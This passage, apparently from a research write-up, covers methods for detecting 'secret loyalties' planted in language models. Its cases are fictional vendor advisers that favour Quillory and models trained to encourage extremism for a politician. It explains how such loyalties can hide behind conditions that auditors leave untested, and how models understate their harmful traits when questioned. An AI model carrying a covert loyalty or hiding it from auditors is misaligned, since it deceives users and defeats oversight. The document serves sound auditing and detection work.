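The control for the vendor models shows how training on a topic can also change a model's choices. bookxd trained it on 1,376 conversations that used the same fictional setting but favoured none of the six vendors. Its 17.2% share for Quillory is close to chance, though with only 59 test prompts the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 29%. Even the top of that interval is far below the most loyal model's 79.7%.

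A single clause that hints at a vendor's advertised strength can raise that vendor's share by as much as 41.5 percentage points (± 2.3). Suppose the training data advertise Quillory as having the best audit logs. The model will then mention Quillory much more often to a user who says they need good audit logs. It should do so, because it is matching a product to a need.

This can mislead anyone testing whether a model is loyal to Quillory when it advises users in regulated industries. Hospitals and banks care about audit logs, so realistic prompts for them tend to mention such things, while prompts for a coffee roaster do not. A fair model would then recommend Quillory more often to the hospitals, just as a loyal one would.

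The base model can't expose the problem because the vendors are invented. It has no information about which of them has good audit logs, so the hint gives it no reason to choose Quillory. The control has learned about the vendors and therefore responds to the hint. For this reason, bookxd recommends comparing loyal models with the control. It also recommends making every test prompt by editing one detail of a prompt from a shared set, so that adding a mention of a hospital doesn't change anything else in the prompt.

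### Subtracting the control

An experimenter can remove the effect of a hint, or of any other cue in a prompt, by measuring it in both models:

loyalty's share of the effect = (loyal with cue − loyal without cue) − (control with cue − control without cue).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Here are made-up rates at which three models pick Quillory. The cue is a sentence saying that the user runs a hospital and needs good audit logs.

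| Model | Without cue | With cue | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 30% | 85% | +55 |
| Matched control | 17% | 55% | +38 |
| Untuned base | 17% | 18% | +1 |

Subtracting the control's change leaves 55 − 38 = 17 points attributable to the loyalty. Subtracting the base model's change instead would leave 54 points, because it would count the effect of the audit logs as favouritism.

In the published results, when the prompt mentioned an unregulated industry, the share of picks going to Quillory fell by 37.3 points in bookxd's model trained on varied data and by 3.4 points in the control. The difference is −33.9 points, so the loyalty training accounts for nearly all of the drop. An inert identifier, a detail that should make no difference, did not change the loyalty-trained model's rate.

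The result for the model trained on repeated data is less reliable. Mentioning one of the regulated industries from its training raised its rate by 16.9 points, while the control's fell by 1.7, a difference of +18.6. But in bookxd's tests, the inert identifier lowered this model's rate by 13.6 points and raised the control's by 3.5, a difference of −17.1, so a meaningless edit moved the result almost as far as the condition did. The +18.6 also combines the noise in four rates. If these were independent, its standard error would be about 11 points, although using the same prompts throughout probably reduces it somewhat.

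The control isn't perfectly matched either. It trained for 232 steps, while both loyal models trained for 1,157. Its training set was almost the same size as the repeated-data model's, but that model went through its data about five times as often. A control trained for as many steps might have learned the vendors' selling points better and responded more strongly to hints, in which case subtracting the existing control's response removes too little. All three models had drifted about equally far from the base on ordinary conversations, but this is only mildly reassuring, because such drift is a weak indicator of how well a model has learned a vendor's features. bookxd also found a significant effect in one of the control's three training runs, where there should have been none.

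Subtracting the control's percentage-point change from the loyal model's can mislead when the loyal model already picks its favourite most of the time. The subtraction assumes that, without the loyalty, a cue would move both models by the same number of points, but a model that starts at 80% can rise by only 20. Suppose a cue takes the loyal model from 80% to 95% and the control from 17% to 58%. The result is 15 − 41 = −26 points, as though the cue had weakened the loyalty.

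One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper limit. The hint raises the control's log-odds by 1.91, and the same increase would take the loyal model from 80% to about 96%. It reached 95%, so on this scale the hint affected both models about equally. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results, because the choice can determine whether they find an effect.

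### The LoyalLens pair

2vane matched the training data much more closely for LoyalLens, one of the July 2026 hackathon projects. The loyal model and its control trained on the same prompts and decisions. Their data differ in about 120 answer tokens, which favour an invented principal in the loyal model's data and are neutral in the control's.

Both models are trained on prompts about the same principal, in the same situations and nearly the same words, so a difference between them can't come from one having seen the name or the subject more often in its prompts. Traces of the training topic that would show up in a comparison with a base model should largely cancel out.

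A detector may be able to tell the two models apart without finding the loyalty. Two training runs with different seeds can end with somewhat different weights even on identical data, and a detector with access to thousands of activations may be able to use these accidental differences. 2vane therefore goes too far in arguing that, with so little difference in the data, any separation between the models must be due to the loyalty. Its detector separated them perfectly, which is what one would expect whether it had found the loyalty or merely learned to recognise two particular models.

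Using the same seed for both runs would remove much of the randomness, so the 120 tokens would cause nearly every remaining difference. Some of those differences could still be side effects. Each changed answer slightly alters the weights, which affects what the model learns from every later example. Consistently favouring one name, whoever it belongs to, may also be easier to learn than giving neutral answers.

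Two of 2vane's other results don't settle whether its detector picks up loyalty or accidental differences between training runs. The separation also appeared in a second family of models, but those models were again trained separately. The pattern that identified loyalty to one principal did not carry over to another. 2vane concludes that the detector works for one principal at a time. That may be right, but a pattern caused by accidental differences would not carry over either.

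A second control trained on exactly the same data as the first would test whether the detector can separate two models when neither has a loyalty. The loyal model could also be compared with a model trained to favour a rival principal just as consistently, so that the two differ only in which principal they favour.

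## Testing whether the loyalty is to one principal under one condition

A matched control can show that the loyalty data changed a model's behaviour, but the change may be broader than the experimenter intended. To check, the experimenter keeps the model fixed and varies the principal and the activation condition separately across conversations.

### Four kinds of conversation

The principal can be the right one or a wrong one, and the condition can be present or absent, which gives four cells. Suppose each user asks the software adviser about one named vendor, and the loyal behaviour is to oversell that vendor's product.

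| Principal | Condition | Example | Claim that lacks support if the cell is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Present | A hospital asks about the favoured vendor | The model has the loyalty at all |
| Right | Absent | A bakery asks about the favoured vendor | The loyalty depends on the condition |
| Wrong | Present | A hospital asks about a rival vendor | The model favours this vendor in particular |
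| Wrong | Absent | A bakery asks about a rival vendor | The condition affects the two vendors differently |

Lamerton and Roger turn the first three cells into scores. If L is the share of conversations in a cell where a judge finds the loyal behaviour, then

- activation rate = L(right principal, condition present)
- activation selectivity = 1 − L(right principal, condition absent)
- principal selectivity = 1 − L(wrong principal, condition present)

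The selectivities mean little without the activation rate, because a model that never behaves loyally scores 100% on both selectivities. The activation rate is just as hard to interpret alone. One of xero91's ten small models, which favours an ideology, has an activation rate of 50% and an activation selectivity of 54.5%, so it behaves loyally in 50% of conversations with the condition and about 45% of those without it. With only a dozen or so conversations of each kind, this difference is no evidence that the condition affects the model's behaviour.

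The fourth cell has no score of its own, and Lamerton and Roger have no separate test set for it. It matters when the second and third cells both show a lot of loyal behaviour. Suppose the adviser oversells the favoured vendor to 80% of hospitals and 50% of bakeries, and the rival to 50% of hospitals. If it oversells the rival to 20% of bakeries, being a hospital adds 30 percentage points for either vendor, so the model's preference for one vendor is unrelated to its habit of overselling to hospitals. If it oversells the rival to 50% of bakeries, being a hospital adds 30 points for the favoured vendor and nothing for the rival, so the loyalty is conditional.

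When the model almost never shows the behaviour for a wrong principal, the condition can't be raising it much for that principal, so the experimenter can omit the fourth cell. This applies to Lamerton and Roger's main models.

### What the refusals taught

Lamerton and Roger tested each model on 200 conversations about the right politician without the activation condition, and on 100 in which an extreme user supported a different politician.

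| Model | Activation selectivity (95% interval) | Principal selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 98.0% (95.0–99.2) | 99% (94.6–99.8) |
| 7B | 98.5% (95.7–99.5) | 100% (96.3–100) |
| 32B | 97.5% (94.3–98.9) | 100% (96.3–100) |
| 7B, no refusals in training | 78.0% (71.8–83.2) | 81% (72.2–87.5) |

The three models trained on diluted data were at least as selective, with activation selectivity between 98.5% and 100% and principal selectivity of 100%.

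The last row of the table shows an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. Without the refusals, the model showed the loyal behaviour in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and 19% of those about other politicians. The refusals therefore account for most of the difference between a loose loyalty and a narrow one, at least in the 7B model.

The 78% activation selectivity averages two very different results. When the user held no extreme view, the model showed the behaviour in 5 of 100 conversations. When the user was extreme but wanted to act against the politician, it did so in 39 of 100, encouraging the politician's opponents. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, when they wanted it to respond only to extreme content that would help the politician. A test set containing only users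 without extreme views would have given an activation selectivity of 95% and missed this problem.

The scores also depend heavily on who wrote the test. In an earlier account of the project, Lamerton and Roger used conversations that resembled the training data. They reported activation selectivity of only 73% to 85% for the main models and 26% for the model without refusals. Principal selectivity was 93% to 100% for the main models and 82% for the model without refusals. The models look more selective on the later conversations, which a different language model wrote. This is odd because models usually do worse on unfamiliar material. Activation rates, however, fell from between 85% and 93% to about 70%. If these are the same models, the later conversations were probably less provocative overall, which would both lower activation rates and raise selectivity.

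The judge's scoring of wrong principals is also a problem. Under the published instructions, the judge decides whether the model encourages extreme action that benefits the right politician. The instructions list encouragement that benefits somebody else as an edge case but give no rule for scoring it. If the judge applied the criterion literally, it would find no such encouragement in any conversation about a wrong principal, and a model that encouraged extreme action for every politician would score 100% on principal selectivity.

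The judge did flag 19 such conversations for the model without refusals, so it wasn't reading the question that literally. Lamerton and Roger also checked six wrong-principal conversations from across their models that the judge had cleared, and agreed with the judge on all six. That is reassuring, though six is a small sample and they may have used the same definition as the judge. It would be safer to replace the politician's name with a placeholder before judging, and ask the judge only whether the model encourages extreme action on behalf of whoever the user supports.

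### Choosing the wrong principals

The 100 wrong-principal conversations covered eight politicians. The model without refusals showed the loyal behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, whom Lamerton and Roger call B₁, and in 10 of 83 about the other seven, including none of the 11 about one politician. Lamerton and Roger report that the politicians with the highest rates share political characteristics with the true principal, and that the model had learned to be loyal to politicians of a certain type.

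This seems right, although the evidence comes mostly from B₁. The order of the other seven could easily be chance, since one of them appears in only four conversations. The judge also overcounted. Lamerton and Roger checked ten flagged wrong-principal conversations by hand and found that three were mistakes, so the true total may be nearer 13 than 19.

The model's encouragement was not spread fairly evenly across the eight politicians, which is evidence against the explanation that training without refusals made it more willing to encourage extremists in general. The untrained model might already be more willing to help B₁'s supporters than the other politicians' supporters, and running it on the same hundred conversations would test this.

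An experimenter's choice of wrong principals can therefore decide the result. The model without refusals would have had a principal selectivity of 47% if all the conversations had been about B₁, and 100% if they had all been about the politician at the bottom of the list. In the second case, the experimenter would have reported a loyalty to one person.

To expose a loyalty to a type of principal, the experimenter needs wrong principals that share the features the model might be responding to. For a politician, these include country, office, ideology and style of speaking. It helps to vary these features separately. One wrong principal could be a politician in a different country with similar views, and another could hold a similar office in the same country but have opposite views. If the model encourages supporters of the first and refuses supporters of the second, it has probably learned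 a loyalty to the views.

The test should, however, distinguish principals that are similar to the true one from those allied with it. A model loyal to a politician might reasonably help that politician's running mate, and one loyal to a vendor might recommend the vendor's subsidiary, because doing so serves the principal. Counting this as a failure would penalise the model for serving its principal intelligently. Lamerton and Roger therefore expect the behaviour to disappear only for principals unrelated to the true one. The model should also be able to say about as much about the wrong principals as about the true one, or it may fail to favour them simply because it has little information about them.

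Some of the wrong principals used in testing should also be absent from the training refusals. A model that has seen refusals for eight named politicians could learn those names as exceptions and still be loyal to every other similar politician. Lamerton and Roger do not list politicians among what they held back for testing, so the near-perfect principal selectivity of their main models may overstate how selective those models would be with a new name.

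Each close match also needs enough conversations of its own. If the main 7B model was tested on the same mix of conversations as the model without refusals, its perfect score includes only 17 about B₁. A model that passed all 17 could still show the loyal behaviour for that politician up to about 18% of the time.

All ten of xero91's models score 100% on principal selectivity, but six score below 100% on activation selectivity, the lowest at 50%. Evidently a model can learn whom to favour without learning exactly when to do so. But xero91 withheld the names of the true principals, so outsiders can't tell whether the wrong principals were similar enough to the true ones to make the perfect scores impressive.

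### Swapping the name in an audit

An auditor who already suspects a particular loyalty can also repeat the audit with other names in place of the suspected principal. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7B model with four other politicians, and told the auditor both the principal and the activation condition. Fixed prompts, such as direct questions and forced openings to a reply, produced evidence of loyalty in 18% of 50 replies for the true principal. For the four alternatives, the figure was between 4% and 8%.

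The true principal had nine hits in 50 replies, and each alternative had between two and four. Compared with a single alternative at four hits (8%), the true principal's lead could well be luck, since two equal rates would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the four alternatives are combined, because together they had at most 14 hits in 200 replies. So the audit supports a loyalty to this politician, but more because the four comparisons agree than because of any one of them.

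The model also sometimes appeared to admit loyalty to the alternative politicians when the prompt suggested it, although nobody had trained it to be loyal to them. Some of these hits may be judging errors, but an auditor who tried only one of these names and got four hits in 50 could easily report the wrong principal.

Lamerton and Roger also repeated the comparison with Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model and scores the transcripts. With 20 conversations per politician, the true principal stood out on three of the four scores they used, which cover traits such as how concerning a transcript is and how far the model cooperated with misuse. These scores measure bad behaviour in general, so they are evidence of loyalty only when compared across the swapped names.

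In a weaker version of the audit, Petri was given the politician's name but not the activation condition, and no meaningful separation appeared. The model rarely showed the behaviour even for the true principal, so there was almost nothing to compare, and the result doesn't count against the loyalty being specific. In the earlier account, Lamerton and Roger similarly saw no meaningful difference using fixed prompts and ten runs per politician. If the true rates are around 18% and 6%, ten runs would typically give two hits for the right name and one or none for a wrong name.

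Small models may also fail the test in freer conversation. When Lamerton and Roger read the Petri transcripts for the earlier account, they found that the 1.5B and 7B models produced harmful replies so broadly that it was hard to attribute them to a loyalty at all. The 32B model's harmful replies were more clearly tied to the politician. The high selectivities on prepared conversations therefore seem less reliable when an auditor improvises, at least in the smaller models.

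Name swaps could in principle be used to search for an unknown loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible condition, then looking for the pair with an unusually high activation rate. With 25 principals, ten conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this requires 5,000 conversations. A longer list of principals quickly makes the search impractical, so they propose starting with the most likely candidates. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also recommends prioritising principals and using matched controls.

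### Conditions with a third kind of prompt

If the activation condition is a fixed phrase, a prompt either contains it or doesn't. With a condition such as "works in a regulated industry", a user may name a regulated industry, name an unregulated one, or mention no industry. The One-Sided Gates project calls this kind of conditional switch a gate, and bookxd explains that the standard test compares only prompts that name a member of the class with neutral prompts, so it leaves out prompts that name a non-member, such as an unregulated industry.

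The project's vendor models show why they should. The following figures are each model's share of picks for Quillory, the favoured vendor, calculated by adding the published changes to the model's rate on the 59 neutral prompts.

| Detail added to the prompt | Varied training data | Repeated training data | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 59.3% | 17.2% |
| Regulated industry from training, such as banking | 78.0% | 76.2% | 15.5% |
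| Regulated industry held back from training, such as nuclear energy | 74.5% | 67.8% | 22.4% |
| Unregulated industry, such as furniture design | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.8% |
| Inert identifier | 79.7% | 45.7% | 20.7% |

The varied-data model has a default preference that it suppresses when the user names an unregulated industry. An experimenter who tested it only on banks and neutral prompts would see 78% and 80%, respectively, and wrongly conclude that the loyalty was unconditional. bookxd reports that across four configurations with the larger training budget, comparing members with neutral prompts found one conditional loyalty, while testing non-members as well found four.

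Testing two sides makes it more likely that a condition will appear by chance, so each result should meet a stricter significance threshold. The varied-data model's drop easily meets it, since a change that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000.

The project's full title says that a secret loyalty can hide on the side nobody tests, which slightly overstates the case for this model. Anyone who counts the picks would notice a preference of 80% against the control's 17%, and even furniture designers get Quillory about three times as often as they would from the control. But the standard test does miss the condition, which could badly mislead an auditor about which users the model treats differently, or about whether the experimenter planted the intended loyalty.

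It also means that activation selectivity has no single value. If picking Quillory counts as the loyal behaviour, the varied-data model has an activation selectivity of 20% on neutral prompts and 58% on non-members. Both figures satisfy the formula, because the condition is absent in each case. Lamerton and Roger's model without refusals had the same ambiguity, since its results for users who weren't extreme were very different from its results for users who were extreme in the wrong direction. Experimenters should report a separate score for each way in which the condition can be absent.

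Comparing banks and similar users directly with unregulated users avoids some of the problems. The first group gets Quillory about 36 percentage points more often in the varied-data model, 31 in the repeated-data model and 2 in the control. The two loyal models look similar on this comparison. They differ mainly in how often users who mention no industry get Quillory, which is 80% of the time in one model and 59% in the other.

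It isn't clear why the default falls on one side of a condition rather than the other. bookxd wrote down an explanation before running the tests, but the results contradicted it, so the project offers no way to choose which side a model will learn.

The held-back industries test whether a model has learned the class of regulated industries or memorised four names. The varied-data model passes in that it treats nuclear energy nearly the same as banking. But it treats prompts with no industry that way too, so it may have failed to recognise nuclear energy as unregulated rather than recognised it as regulated. Unregulated industries that never appeared in training would be a better test of a model that works by exclusion. In the repeated-data model, held-back industries raised the rate by 8.5 points, half as much as the industries from training, and bookxd could not distinguish that rise from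 zero.

The inert identifier did not change the varied-data model's rate, so that model's drop was probably a response to the industry and not to the added detail itself. In the repeated-data model, the identifier lowered Quillory's share by as much as an unregulated industry did. Compared with prompts containing the inert identifier, this model favours Quillory more for regulated users and treats unregulated users no differently, as the experimenters intended. It appears to favour Quillory slightly more for regulated users and slightly less for unregulated users when compared with prompts that had nothing added. With 59 prompts and a noisy baseline, the evidence is too weak to choose firmly between these descriptions.

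bookxd acknowledges another weakness. The prompts that name unregulated industries insert the industry at a different position from the one it had in training, and bookxd regards this as a real problem for the estimates of how models respond to regulated industries. A model that had learned to look for the user's industry in one place might overlook it in another. If it overlooked a bank, the prompt would look neutral and the loyalty would seem not to depend on banks. This would be less likely to create the drop for unregulated users, since a model that overlooked the furniture designer should have gone on recommending Quillory. It could, however, make the drop look smaller than it is. Running every industry in both positions, with the inert identifier in both as well, would show how much of each result comes from the position.

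## Measuring whether a preference is present

All these comparisons between conversations require measuring how strongly the model favours the principal. Experimenters do this in four main ways, and each can miss a loyalty that another would detect.

| Measure | What the experimenter records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice share | How often the model picks the principal from a set of options | Favouritism too weak to change the pick |
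| Log-probability margin | How much more probable the principal's option is than a rival's | Favouritism in the reasoning or wording that leads up to a choice |
| Admission | How often the model says that it favours the principal | Loyalties that the model hides or cannot describe |
| Judged behaviour | How often a person or another model finds loyal behaviour in a conversation | Loyal behaviour that the judge's instructions don't cover |

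### Shares of choices

A choice share is easiest to interpret when the experimenter knows the chance rate. bookxd's repeated-data model picked Quillory on 35 of the 59 neutral prompts (59.3%). A model with no favourite among the six vendors would average just under 10, and would reach 35 less than once in a trillion tests. The result clearly indicates a loyal model, yet the model's page describes it as "the no-loyalty reference". This is almost certainly a copying error, because the same sentence appears on the control's page, where it is correct.

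Real brands have no such chance rate. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product, using several types of question. The models mostly said Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common brand differed between these two types of question in 26 of the 42 categories. An experimenter who planted a loyalty to Brooks and then asked for recommendations would often find apparent loyalty in unmodified models too.

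The loyal model and its control therefore need to answer the same type of question. Exact wording seems to matter less. Parikh reworded the recommendation request twice for a subset of 14 models, and the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. The order of the options also matters, because models without chat training tend to favour the first brand in a list. Parikh showed each list in both orders to cancel this out.

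Other companies' models can also serve as a baseline. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. Models don't generally favor their maker's products, since Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

Experimenters also have to decide how to handle answers that contain no choice. In Parikh's two-step questions, 17% of replies committed to no brand. The control's 17.2% share for Quillory corresponds to 10 picks out of 58, not 59, so one of its answers is probably missing from the count. One missing answer hardly matters, but if a loyal model declined to choose whenever a rival was plainly better, dropping those answers would remove the cases in which an honest adviser would have recommended the rival.

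For similar reasons, bookxd advises reporting the full distribution of picks across all six vendors. Two models could each pick Quillory 17% of the time, while one spreads its other picks evenly and the other picks Sablewick 67% of the time. The second would be a poor control, even though its Quillory share matches chance. The distribution also helps explain changes in that share. The varied-data model's share for Quillory fell from about 80% to 42% when the user worked in an unregulated industry. If the lost picks spread across all five rivals, the preference for Quillory probably weakened. If they all went to Ostrel, the model may have a second favourite, or the prompt may hint at something Ostrel advertises.

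### Reading probabilities instead of choices

bookxd's models answered by greedy decoding, which means always outputting the most probable next token. This can make a slight preference look overwhelming. If a model gave Quillory a 20% probability on every prompt and each rival 16%, greedy decoding would pick Quillory every time.

Recording only a model's greedy choice, the option it gives the highest probability, can hide a large change in preference. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a model choosing between two nappy brands after one cuts its price. If the probability of choosing the discounted brand rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the greedy choice stays the same, but a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 changes it.

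An experimenter who can see the probabilities can avoid both problems by calculating a log-probability margin:

y = ln P(principal's option) − ln P(rival's option).

A margin of zero means the two options are equally probable, and a margin of 1.1 means the principal's option is about three times as probable as the other.

Sun and Zhang prove that averaging a model's probabilities and averaging its sampled choices converge on the same value, and that the probabilities vary less from run to run. In their experiment on simulated shoppers, reading the probabilities reduced the computation needed for an accurate estimate by a factor of up to 20.

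The proof applies to the point where the model makes its choice, in text it wrote itself. Experimenters often supply the opening words instead, as a shortcut. Parikh started replies with "I'd pick" and read the probability of each brand coming next. For one training stage of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, this method gave a 51% share to the brand that models generally pick, measured against the brand they generally name. The share was only 36% when the model chose freely. The two methods agreed within a few points for most of the other models and stages, but experimenters should check some sampled answers because they can't assume the methods will agree.

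Long or unusual names also tend to have lower probabilities because they take more tokens to complete, so a raw margin between Quillory and Ostrel partly reflects the names themselves. Subtracting the control's margin on the same prompt should remove most of this effect.

Measuring the margin between two options also makes a model appear to have a preference, whether or not it has a meaningful one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

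Removing those weak preferences made the rest more informative. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation between the values it endorsed and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when staying neutral in the dilemmas was also an option, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

It makes sense to test for loyalty both with and without letting the model decline to choose. Forcing a choice may make a trivial preference look like loyalty, but letting the model decline may miss a real loyalty, since a model can answer "it depends" in a test and still favour the principal when a customer needs a single recommendation.

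### Asking the model

Asking a model about its preferences is the easiest way to measure them, but generally a poor one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the experimenters described a situation and asked directly, the correlation was only +0.04. It rose to +0.22 when they asked in which of two situations the model would be more likely to show a behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general gave +0.16, so the models' answers about themselves contained little information specific to them. The models also understated their harmful behaviour.

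Some models make the opposite error and confess to traits that nobody trained into them. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the base for the original AuditBench models, confessed to four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself. It did so on 7 or 8 of 40 questions about each trait, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. An admission rate of 20% could therefore be strong evidence of a planted trait in a Qwen model but no evidence in a Llama model.

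The admission rate also depends on how forthcoming the model is. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, and the models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives. A model with a higher admission rate than another may therefore have a stronger loyalty, or it may be more forthcoming about the same loyalty.

Asking a model which software vendor it likes best only produces a description of what it might do. This is one reason to prefer choices that have consequences within the test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. Asking a model to recommend software is similar, because the recommendation is itself the behaviour of interest.

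An admission is still useful when it is specific. A model that correctly names the principal, the condition and the behaviour has supplied three details that would be hard to guess together, and an auditor can test each one. A vague statement about hidden goals gives the auditor much less to test.

### What zero admissions in 30 means

Lamerton and Roger tried each questioning technique on each model 30 times at each affordance level. When the auditor didn't know the principal, the result was always zero, though the true rate may not have been.

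The usual textbook interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], is useless when the observed rate p in n attempts is zero. It runs from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 30 attempts leave no uncertainty about the true rate.

The Wilson interval instead asks which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

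[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For zero successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). With 30 attempts, the upper limit is 3.84/33.84, or about 11%. A technique that worked 11% of the time would have about a 3% chance of failing 30 times in a row.

The calculation assumes 30 independent attempts, but Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three answers to each. If a prompt fails once, it will probably fail again, so the second and third answers add less information than the first. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the effective number of attempts is roughly

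30 / (1 + 2ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, there are effectively 15 attempts, and the upper limit rises to 20%. If the three answers always agree, there are effectively only ten, and the limit is 28%. An experimenter can't estimate ρ from thirty failures, and so can say only that the limit lies between 11% and 28%. Writing 30 different prompts would have taken little more work and would have reduced the problem.

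Pooling the five techniques gives 150 attempts and an upper limit of about 2.5% on the success rate. However, the attempts came from 50 prompts, and if answers to the same prompt always agree, the limit is 7%. The pooled limit also applies to the average across the five techniques, so one of them could still work fairly often.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. In its simulations, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. When the questions came in related groups, methods that ignored the grouping also performed badly.

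### Errors by model judges

A program can count mentions of Quillory, but it can't easily tell whether a reply encourages extremism. Lamerton and Roger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge to assess each reply separately, and a conversation counted as loyal if any reply in it was loyal.

Flagging a whole conversation because of a single flagged reply lets small errors build up. The conversations averaged about ten replies each, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent replies, independently of one another, would wrongly flag nearly 10% of innocent conversations. The actual judge flagged at most one in 100 wrong-principal conversations for each main model, so its error rate must be below 1% per reply when a model refuses clearly. It probably makes more mistakes on borderline replies.

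Lamerton and Roger's hand check of 50 conversations shows where the judge's errors fell.

| Type of conversation | Judge's verdict | Checked | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right principal, condition present | Loyal | 14 | 12 |
| Right principal, condition present | Not loyal | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong principal, condition present | Loyal | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong principal, condition present | Not loyal | 6 | 6 |
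| Right principal, condition absent | Loyal | 6 | 6 |
| Right principal, condition absent | Not loyal | 6 | 6 |

The judge agreed with the hand labels on 45 of the 50 conversations, or 90%, and all five errors were false positives. But Lamerton and Roger chose roughly balanced numbers of each type, so 90% isn't the accuracy to expect on an ordinary batch. The results for each verdict are more informative, with 25 of the 30 "loyal" verdicts correct and all 20 of the others. Even then, finding no misses in 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 16% among the conversations the judge cleared.

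Only seven of the ten flags on wrong-principal conversations were correct, so the count for the 7B model trained without refusals falls from 19 in 100 to about 13 (19 × 0.7).

That estimate is rough, because the 95% interval for seven out of ten is 40% to 89%, which would put the true number between about 8 and 17. The estimate also assumes that the judge missed nothing. If it missed 5% of the 81 conversations it cleared, the number would rise by about four. Still, the low end is well above the main 7B model's zero, so the loyalty almost certainly spread to other politicians.

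The judge of the questioning audits had a harder task, because models often invent hidden loyalties under pressure. Although the judge's instructions included a warning about this, the hand check confirmed only 71 of its 106 flags, a precision of 67%.

A judge can have low precision even if it rarely flags a reply by mistake. The audits produced 7,500 replies, and if the 106 flags came from all of them, the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 of the replies that contained no admission. Real admissions were so rare that even this low error rate produced a third of the flags. The detections listed as hand-verified add up to 103, but only 71 flags passed verification, so the two figures may cover different sets of replies.

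A hand check of flagged replies removes false positives but can't recover missed admissions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error. Let θ be the true rate of loyal behaviour, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of loyal cases it flags) and t its specificity (the share of innocent cases it clears). The judge will then report a rate of

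r = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t),

which an experimenter can rearrange to get

θ = (r + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

Suppose a judge catches every loyal conversation but wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. A true activation rate of 70% will appear as 71.5%, but a true rate of 2% for wrong principals will appear as 6.9%, more than three times the true value. False positives therefore make a model look less selective than it is, while barely changing its measured activation rate.

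The correction needs accurate values of s and t, which can differ between the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which a judge graded one model's biology answers far more accurately than another's. Applying the same pair of error rates to both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

A loyal model and its control could easily cause the same problem. Suppose both encourage extremism in 10% of conversations, but the loyal model writes more warmly, so the judge wrongly flags 10% of its other conversations and only 2% of the control's. If the judge also catches every real case, it will report 19% for the loyal model and 12% for the control. Experimenters should therefore label some conversations from each model by hand. Lamerton and Roger's 50 hand-labeled conversations came only from trained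 models, so they can't show whether the judge makes the same errors on untrained ones.

### Comparing answers to paired prompts

bookxd tested each model on the same 59 prompts with and without an added detail. The two sets of answers are not independent, because a prompt that strongly suggests Quillory in one version will probably do so in the other. The exact McNemar test takes advantage of this pairing by ignoring every prompt on which the answer stays the same.

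Suppose the added detail makes the model drop Quillory on b prompts and switch to Quillory on c prompts. If the detail has no systematic effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of b + c. When b and c are equal, p is 1.

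bookxd publishes the net change and the p-value for each test but not the number of flips. Recomputing the test for different splits gives the counts below, which are the only ones that reproduce both published figures for the repeated-data model.

| Detail added to the prompt | Dropped Quillory | Switched to Quillory | Net change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated industry | 14 | 6 | −8 | 0.115 |
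| Inert identifier | 16 | 8 | −8 | 0.152 |
| Regulated industry from training | 5 | 15 | +10 | 0.041 |
| Regulated industry held back from training | 9 | 14 | +5 | 0.405 |

The 20 flips in the unregulated industries could have formed 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns. Of these, 60,460 have six or fewer switches to Quillory. Doubling that share to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 0.115.

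The inert identifier also produced a net change of eight, but its p-value is higher because eight is a smaller imbalance among 24 flips than among 20. Reporting only the net change, which is 13.6 percentage points in both cases, leaves out this difference.

The flip counts also suggest that the model's choices were unstable. Adding an irrelevant detail changed whether it picked Quillory on 24 of the 59 prompts. Greedy decoding may be partly responsible, since a tiny shift in probability can change the pick when two vendors are nearly tied. Log-probability margins for the same prompts would show whether the vendors were that close.

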